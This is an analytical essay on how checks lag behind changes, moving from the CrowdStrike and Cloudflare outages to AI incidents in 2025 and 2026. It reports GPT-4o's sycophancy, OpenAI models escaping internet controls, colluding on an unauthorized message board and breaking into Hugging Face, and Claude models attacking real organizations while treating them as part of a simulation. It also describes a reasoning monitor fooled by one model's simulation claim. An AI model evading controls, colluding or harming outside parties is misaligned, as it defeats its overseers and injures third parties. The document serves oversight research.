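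CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centers.

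CrowdStrike released two kinds of update. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to get them early, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which describe new kinds of attack to look for, had to pass an automatic validator and then went to all customers at once. *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing transcript, records Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, saying that the company sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day and that content had "not previously been treated as code".

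In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new template for content that detects attacks that exploit the way Windows programs communicate. The template had 21 fields, but CrowdStrike's software supplied values for only 20. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch for nearly five months because the automated tests, and all four content updates that used the template in March and April, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never had to read the missing one.

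On July 19 a new update checked that field for a specific value. The validator was written as if the program would supply 21 values, so it passed the update. The program then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but at first people had to repair the crashed machines by hand.

CrowdStrike says it trusted the update because of a test it ran in March, its confidence in the validator, and four earlier successful releases. But those releases were no evidence about the last field, because none of them had used it. In terms of the power prior, the company in effect gave the old record a weight of one on this point when it should have given it zero.

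Meyers also testified that CrowdStrike had used its validation process for a decade without such an incident. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If worldwide crashes happened at random three times a decade on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The thousands of updates sent in that decade don't change this, because each one was another chance for a crash.

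The company had a good reason to move fast, since customers aren't protected against the newest attacks until they receive the latest content update. But it decided how carefully to release an update mainly by its type. The clinic team does the same when it auto-approves the command that runs the tests, whatever the tests contain.

### Cloudflare's configuration changes

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, also treated software and settings differently. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new software version went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, and the system automatically restored the old version if something looked wrong. A configuration change, which alters the settings of software already in use, reached the whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused large outages less than three weeks apart.

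Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers changed access permissions on a database on November 18, 2025. An automatic query used this database to build a file for detecting bots. Whoever wrote the query had assumed it would return entries from only one part of the database. After the change it also returned duplicates from another part, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 entries, which had seemed ample because it normally used about 60, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

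The engineers had introduced the database change gradually, so the system sometimes built a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept failing and recovering. They first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

On December 5, engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites. They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the higher limit, so they turned it off, which seemed safe because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. They did this with a *killswitch*, a way to disable a misbehaving rule quickly, and this second change went to every server at once.

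Cloudflare's engineers had been careful with a change they thought was risky, but another change, which they thought was harmless, caused an outage (Cloudflare, 2025). They made that change with a killswitch that the company had used several times before, and they followed the written procedure. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule that starts another set of rules, though, and doing so exposed an error that had been in the code for many years. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for 25 minutes.

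Cloudflare already knew that global changes could be dangerous. In July 2019 it had sent new firewall rules worldwide all at once, although it released software progressively. One of the rules overloaded its servers, and traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to its first statement. In a later postmortem, Cloudflare (2019) called the ability to deploy rules quickly and globally a critical feature. Six years later, it was still making some configuration changes that way. After the November outage it promised customers that it would stop single updates from causing such widespread damage, but it had not finished this work by December 5. The fixes it published in November also included more global killswitches.

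The Cloudflare case is better evidence of a lasting habit than the CrowdStrike case, because the practice survived a serious failure. It doesn't show that people had forgotten the danger, since Cloudflare needs to respond to attackers quickly and its managers may have accepted the risk knowingly.

In 2026 Cloudflare announced it had finished the repairs. It now releases most internal configuration changes in steps and watches for trouble at each one. If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. The company also wrote down its engineering rules and has AI code reviewers flag changes that may break them. It believes these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages. That is probably true, but its engineers wrote some of the rules with those outages in mind. The AI reviewers are now part of Cloudflare's oversight, so when it replaces the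 model behind them, it will need to check whether the new one catches the same violations.

### Claude Code and the review that a newer model passed

The fourth company, Anthropic, was changing an AI product, its coding agent Claude Code. In early March 2026, some users began to complain that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

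| Change | In effect | Checks before release | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default amount of reasoning | March 4 to April 7 | Internal tests found slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users preferred better results |
| Delete old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by staff | It deleted reasoning again on every later turn |
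| Limit the length of the model's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing | A wider set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure |

The lower reasoning setting was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked, but the deletion was a bug that made the model forget why it had taken earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated changes, including an experiment limited to staff, also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and afterwards decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

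During the investigation, Anthropic repeated its automated code review of the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, missed it. This suggests that keeping an old AI reviewer can leave a check weaker than it needs to be. But the test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the postmortem doesn't include either model's false alarm count. It is also unclear from the postmortem how much of the improvement came from the extra code rather than the newer model. Anthropic had not yet released Opus 4.7 when the faulty change went out.

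The length limit is the only one of the three that came from replacing a model. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic reconsidered its harness and adjusted its instructions before the launch. The adjustment made both models perform somewhat worse, and Anthropic's evaluations beforehand did not detect this. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and to apply an instruction written for one model only to that model.

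### A stale habit or an ordinary bug

Every case except the change in default reasoning involved a technical mistake. Even a suitable check misses some mistakes, so a miss alone doesn't show that the check was out of date. To call a practice stale, we need to know that it was once justified and that something then changed.

| Case | Technical fault | Trusted practice | Was it once justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
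| Knight Capital | Power Peg could no longer stop | Leaving unused code on live servers | Mostly, while no orders carried the old flag |
| CrowdStrike | 21 fields but 20 values | Sending content to everyone at once | Doubtful, since any bad update could have spread this way |
| Cloudflare, November | A query returned duplicates | Assuming the query would see one part of the database | Yes, until the permissions changed |
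| Cloudflare, December | An error in handling one kind of rule | Using the killswitch without a gradual release | Only for the kinds of rule it had already disabled |
| Claude Code, deletion bug | Reasoning deleted repeatedly | Relying on the usual reviews and tests | Probably, and nothing suggests that they had become laxer |

Knight's unused code comes closest to a stale habit. Leaving it in place did no harm for nine years, until the reused flag made it dangerous. Cloudflare's November query also relied on a fact that stopped being true, but this was an assumption in software, like the velocity limit in the Ariane rockets, not something people kept doing.

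With CrowdStrike's update and Cloudflare's killswitch, people relied on a track record that had never covered the new case, rather than one that had expired. This may be the more useful warning for an organization that switches AI models, because a new model starts with no track record of its own.

The cases also differ in how much a better check could have helped. A second person who compared the eight servers could have found Knight's missing code. A single test with a real value in the last field would have exposed CrowdStrike's error. But Anthropic's bug got past many different checks, and it's hard to name an obvious one the company neglected. Gradual release would probably have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's update and both Cloudflare changes, though it would not have removed the errors.

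### What company postmortems leave out

The account of Knight comes from a regulator, the SEC, rather than from the company, and Allspaw argues that it can't serve as a postmortem. The SEC was checking Knight's conduct against its rules, so its order contains little about how things looked to the people involved. Allspaw would have asked, for example, why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the order and an SEC press release (2013).

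Allspaw also warns against judging controls by the size of the loss. The SEC found that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed", but Knight's staff presumably thought they were, or they would have changed them. A commenter on Kitchen Soap objected that the finding was not just hindsight, because the SEC had required independent limits on orders before the accident. Both points can be right, since Knight may have broken a sensible rule for reasons nobody outside the company knows.

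Companies have other reasons to leave things out of their own accounts. They write for customers who want to know that the problem is fixed, and they may expect lawsuits. The safety researcher Richard Cook, in another comment on Allspaw's post, observed that postmortems generally include only causes that people think they can change. Accident reports don't list gravity as a cause, for example. A long-standing belief that configuration is safe is harder to describe and fix than a missing test.

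The CrowdStrike root cause analysis explains a technical or testing failure in five of its six findings. The other finding says only that each update should be released in stages, without explaining why the company hadn't staged them before. Part of the explanation came out two months later, when members of Congress questioned Meyers under oath.

Even basic facts can vary between accounts of the same outage. The timeline Cloudflare published on the day of the November outage shows that customers had serious problems for about three hours. A month later, Cloudflare gave the length as about two hours and ten minutes. The company may have been using a different definition of the outage, but it didn't explain the change.

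The most important omission for the study of review shortcuts is how carefully people checked. Anthropic reports that its deletion bug passed multiple human reviews, but not how long the reviewers spent on the change or how much of it they read. The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so careful reviewers could easily have missed it. The published account is also consistent with reviewers skimming the change because earlier ones had been fine.

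## AI company incidents where checks lagged behind newer models

Anthropic's deletion bug was a fault in the software around a model. In three other cases from 2025 and 2026, the model itself behaved harmfully, and people at the AI company either missed it or saw signs of it and carried on. AI companies are a good place to look for carry-over because they work with each new model before their customers do and often test it much as they tested the last one.

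As with the software outages, though, a failure alone doesn't show that a habit was outdated. Someone may have left a connection open, or a warning may never have reached the person who could act on it, and either could happen with a company's first model.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please people. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the update got through the company's review.

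By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it had a standard set of checks for them:

- Automated tests covered skills such as math and coding, as well as chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
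- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

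The mistake was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

The missing test explains why the automated checks found nothing, but not why the testers' doubts counted for so little. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, considered the dismissal of those doubts the biggest mistake. They carried little weight partly because of how OpenAI approved releases. It had used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it did not treat personality as a formal ground for stopping a release.

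OpenAI's account leaves out what the testers thought of earlier updates, so it is unclear whether that norm was a stale habit. Staff could have learned to discount the testers' doubts if they had often felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. But if the testers' impressions had never conflicted with the numbers before, staff had no such habit to carry over and made a poor decision.

The user trial is a better candidate for an outdated check. The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and the trial also counted these ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings is likely to get them in a trial, whether or not it has become more helpful, so a good result was weaker evidence for this update than for earlier ones. OpenAI doesn't make this argument. It says only that the trial lacked the right signals, and that the new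 reward was one of several changes that probably combined to cause the problem.

OpenAI also observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does less damage to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet than to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. So checks can become too lax even if the new model is no more sycophantic than the old one, because people have started to rely on the model for something else.

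After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve the model's behavior explicitly before each launch and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when metrics look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The company had not announced the rolled-back update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it later concluded that no launch should count as small. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake by letting an update's type largely determine how carefully it was released.

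### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the tests were supposed to measure the models' full capabilities.

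OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Its staff had several opportunities to stop the models before the break-in, which took place between July 11 and 13:

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw a model using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report doesn't cover the team's response |
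| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5–6 | An internal service had failed, and responders found that models had taken control of it | They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt version |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
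| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert led back to the hacking tests | Staff investigated and soon began shutting the tests down |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking their models to the break-in | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

Some of OpenAI's tests needed web pages or extra software, so the company gave models limited ways to get them. OpenAI says that its controls balanced security and usefulness according to "OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". This is the closest it comes to saying that the controls reflected outdated assumptions. The staff who set them up may have been thinking about earlier, weaker models, or they may have thought carefully about the current ones and underestimated them.

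The focus of OpenAI's monitoring is somewhat better evidence of carry-over. The company already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had focused more on models its own staff used for coding than on research and testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but the company improved that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

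Of these decisions, the on-call staff's advice on June 27 most resembles a habit. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff could easily have taken an alert as a sign that the test was working. That shortcut is sensible only if models always stay inside the test. If the staff had learned it from models that did, it would have been an outdated habit. But OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, and it doesn't report how many similar alerts the staff had handled or whether they knew what another team had seen in May.

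Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* was harsher, saying the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

From the outside, the sequence at OpenAI looks like Vaughan's normalization of deviance, but the information may simply not have reached the right people. Staff saw something odd in May, judged something similar tolerable in June, and restarted the tests in July after a serious compromise. In Vaughan's account of the space shuttle, the same engineers kept returning to their own earlier decisions and used them as precedents. At OpenAI, some of the people in charge may never have received the warning, so they couldn't have grown used to it. The responders on June 27 knew the models were exchanging messages, yet OpenAI reports that in early July the existence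 of the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

The restart on July 7 is easier to connect to an existing routine. Responders found a security hole, closed it, and told the maker of the affected software. That is normally the right way to deal with a product flaw, but it was not enough here because the models still had the same reasons to look for another way out. They reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI now says that behavior like this doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing a separate procedure for it. The responders may well have used a good routine for the wrong kind of problem, though OpenAI doesn't say how they decided to resume.

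A missed warning at an AI company can also affect how the next model behaves. The research model was partly trained while models could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for going beyond what they were allowed to do. If staff had acted on what they saw in May, the model they tested in July might have behaved differently. At NASA, a damaged seal on one flight could not have changed the next shuttle in this way.

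OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about a model and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. As far as anyone outside can tell, the practice on June 27 was to continue a test unless someone found a reason to stop it.

Outside researchers have examined the models' behavior more closely than the staff's. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 running copies of the models had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, some after recognizing that it was outside their task. Their work did not cover the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The period they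 studied included June 27, but nearly all the records they reviewed came from July 7 or later.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

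All the runs took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between them.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

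For about six months, successive models attacked real systems in these tests without anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticing. Two of the affected organizations had also not noticed the attacks when Anthropic first contacted them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains much of the delay. The company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the correct setup of the test environment. It had no adequate process for verifying that the environment was sealed, and the instructions did not explicitly limit which systems Claude could attack. Staff monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

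Sampling is a weak check against rare events. A random 1% sample of all transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs (1 − 0.99⁷), and a 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance. These sample sizes are illustrations, because Anthropic did not publish the real share in its August post. Reviewers could also have missed the problem in a transcript they picked, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work by the model.

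The light checking may reflect a belief carried over from earlier models. In July Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that it needed to change this way of thinking as models become more capable. It had started running hacking tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a set of 40 exercises. A model that struggles with the exercises probably can't do much damage through an open connection, so one layer of defense may have been adequate then. Anthropic doesn't claim this, and it may never have deliberately decided that one layer was enough.

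Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because of its new Mythos model. It also tightened the isolation of its computing systems, expanded its monitoring and froze changes to its training environments for about a month. The company later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. People there knew that a more capable model called for different controls, and they changed many of them, so simple forgetfulness is a less likely explanation for leaving evaluations much as they were.

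An organization that has just reviewed its oversight may be especially slow to suspect problems in the parts it left out. This could happen to the clinic team if it rewrote its review checklist for a new model but didn't review the permission list.

Still, the open connection can be explained without any organizational habit. Two companies misunderstood each other about how a test environment was set up, which could have happened in their first week of working together. A habit is more helpful in explaining why nobody looked for so long, though a simpler possible explanation is that each company assumed the other was checking.

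### Anthropic's second explanation

In its July post, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so it had arguably acted reasonably in treating real systems as part of the exercise. On September 9, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew much of this explanation and said it had found two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm.

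The revision came partly from an experiment in which researchers resumed Mythos 5's attack from particular points in its record, after changing what the model could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did little to change its actions. It backed off only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

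Anthropic conceded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, since its evidence was what Claude had said. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The first explanation had also made newer models look better than they were. The internal research model, the latest of the three in the July post, was the only one that stopped on its own after realizing its target was real. Anthropic noted that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving more appropriately. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most cases, so stopping may have been luck. Relaxing the checks because of that single run would have been a mistake.

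Later comparisons were more informative because they involved many runs. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models seem better, although Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts their real behavior. Even a 30% rate would be far too high for a team to leave them unwatched.

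Anthropic then tested whether its current monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. Tools that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Tools that review a model's written reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. That model had reasoned at length that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Of the three cases, this is the most direct evidence that a check can work on one model and fail on another. A company that had tested the tool only on Opus 4.7's transcripts would have had good reason to trust it but been badly prepared for Mythos 5.

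### Harm without a misconfigured test

In one incident that summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, not through misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

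Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but it no longer is. This looks more like carry-over than anything in Irregular's environments does, because the institute had chosen the arrangement and kept using it when a more capable model arrived. The institute may have had good reasons to keep it, even if it knew the models had changed. Internet access makes a test more realistic, and a standard arrangement makes it easier to compare models.

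On October 9, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around limits on what they could access, or run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

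Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, suggesting that it had seen someone matching a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic has since restricted internet access during testing. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents.

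Haiku 4.5 was neither Anthropic's newest model nor its most capable. A check can be too weak even for a model the company has had for months, so not every failure comes from oversight lagging behind a newer model. These cases came from both ordinary internal use and tests, so a single partner's mistake can't explain them all.

### Weighing the simpler explanations

Much of the argument over these incidents mixes up why a model had the opportunity to do harm, why it took that opportunity, and why nobody stopped it sooner. Stale habits mainly help explain why people were slow to notice and act. Other explanations are often about the model's opportunity or behavior, so they can be true even if a stale habit also contributed to the delay.

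Claude reached the internet from Irregular's environments because of a misconfiguration, but that doesn't explain why nobody noticed for six months. OpenAI's models got out mainly by finding previously unknown weaknesses. Misconfiguration had nothing to do with the GPT-4o incident.

Miscommunication better explains what happened between Anthropic and Irregular, and probably also what happened at OpenAI, where people saw different parts of the same problem in May, June and July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents were a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since all four happened in one partner's environments. That is a reasonable account of how the connection came to be open, but it leaves out Anthropic's conclusion that its models reasoned badly once online. The headline is also misleading, because Anthropic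 had already found all four incidents when it ran the larger search.

Time pressure is plausible in all three cases, but there is little direct evidence of it in the decisions that mattered most. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about those environments as false alarms. This is the clearest record in the three cases of reviewers approving something they should have stopped, but it concerns training, not the hacking tests. OpenAI resumed its tests within about a day of finishing its repairs, which suggests some urgency, but the company mentions no deadline for the tests or for the GPT-4o update.

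The models' misalignment explains why the harm happened once there was an opportunity for it. OpenAI describes its models' behavior as misaligned and thinks that broken tests made it worse. Its hacking test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones the models discussed on their message board. This explains well why the models looked for ways to cheat, but it doesn't excuse a failure of oversight, because oversight is meant to catch models that misbehave.

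Anthropic's light checking of outside tests is the strongest case among the three companies' practices that plausibly became outdated. The company had decided that newer models needed stronger controls, had strengthened them elsewhere, and later identified this as the area it had missed. OpenAI's reliance on user ratings for GPT-4o is the second strongest, since a change in training made those ratings less informative. The June 27 decision is the most striking case and the hardest to classify, because its classification depends entirely on what a few people were thinking that day.

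### What the staff's reasons might have been

OpenAI has described what its staff decided, and sometimes what they knew, but has explained very little of their reasoning. A short record of the alerts that the on-call staff had handled in the months before June 27 would help a great deal. If they had correctly cleared dozens of similar alerts from earlier models, their advice would look like a review shortcut that had worked until the models changed. If they had never seen such an alert, it would look like an ordinary misjudgment under uncertainty. They may instead have been worried but not thought they had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause or end such activity suggests that this wasn't clear enough before.

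In Anthropic's case, it is unclear who was responsible for confirming that Irregular's environments were sealed, or whether earlier models had used the same open connection without doing harm. If they had, the case would resemble the Therac-20, where a fault went unnoticed for years because something else kept it from hurting anyone. Anthropic did not say in its July or August posts when the connection was first opened.

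Some of this may still become public. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks. Its investigators can read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with them. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. It has published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that document, without the wider access METR was later promised, and did not interview the people who ran the tests.

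## Usage data and engineering reports from coding agents

Incident reports cover days when something went wrong, but coding agents also leave records of ordinary days, because they often ask permission before they act and the harness can log each answer. The logs show how the freedom people give an agent changes as those people gain experience and as newer models arrive, but not why people approved a request.

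### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Much of the public data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from customers' own products built on Claude, where Anthropic could see only single actions. The findings on users' habits come from Claude Code because Anthropic could follow whole sessions there.

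People with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user stops it.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model.

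### Why a smooth rise suggests accumulated trust

If people judged each model afresh, this curve should change visibly after a release. Long turns might become rarer for a week or two while users tested the new model, or suddenly more common once they found it was better. Anthropic saw no such jumps and concluded that improved capability can't be the whole explanation. The company suggests that heavy users were gradually coming to trust the tool, that they were trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. If trust is a large part of the explanation, users probably gave each new model the trust that earlier ones had earned.

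The data allow other explanations, though. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so people could trust it more without its turns getting longer. Users also switch models on different days, so a sudden change in each person's behavior could look gradual in the average. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and Anthropic's possible explanations include a user base that doubled within weeks and people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Similar shifts could have helped raise the curve before then.

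The rise in auto-approve is even harder to connect to a change of model, because Anthropic plots it against experience rather than time. Everyone in that analysis had signed up after September 19, 2025, and users probably had newer models by the time they reached 750 sessions, so their experience increased as the models improved. People who disliked working with an agent may also have quit before 750 sessions. And Claude Code at that time asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may just be people finding the auto-approve setting.

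Some of the evidence suggests that trust in coding agents is justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions from an overlapping and later period. A prompt from an expert in the task's subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions ended in verified success more than twice as often. Experts' prompts still led to more actions after the researchers controlled for the kind of work and the model family, so some people may hand over more work because they know what to ask for. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. The evidence of success also included passing tests, which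 is weak evidence if the tests don't check the work properly.

### Whether interruptions can replace approvals

Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a change in how users supervise Claude. A new user who approves every step seldom needs to stop Claude halfway, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong. On this view, the clinic team's auto-approve setting would not indicate weaker oversight if the developers were watching the agent work.

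That may be right for many users, but the reasons people gave for interrupting don't settle it. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these cases are clearly about preventing harm. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures for auto-approve and interruptions are also separate averages, so we can't tell whether the people who stopped approving steps were the ones who interrupted more.

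A person who refuses a request stops the action before it happens, while a person who interrupts may be too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its customers' products were irreversible, so a late interruption is less worrying for most work, but watching is a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, and most said they rarely monitored an agent while it worked. The developers usually gave agents small tasks that ended quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so their habits may differ from those of people who leave Claude Code running for 45 minutes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic than Anthropic,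 arguing that long use of agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs, so an experienced user may be less able to intervene well. Their position paper draws mostly on older research about automation and doesn't measure how well Claude Code's users supervise it.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company connects this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure was 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

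A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are fatigued. If 7% of an agent's requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 93%. A reviewer who paid no attention and refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate, but would approve about 93% of the bad requests. Most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic says. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

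Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they can push back when they have something to consider. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a request to list the files in a folder. For example, a developer may want a different design.

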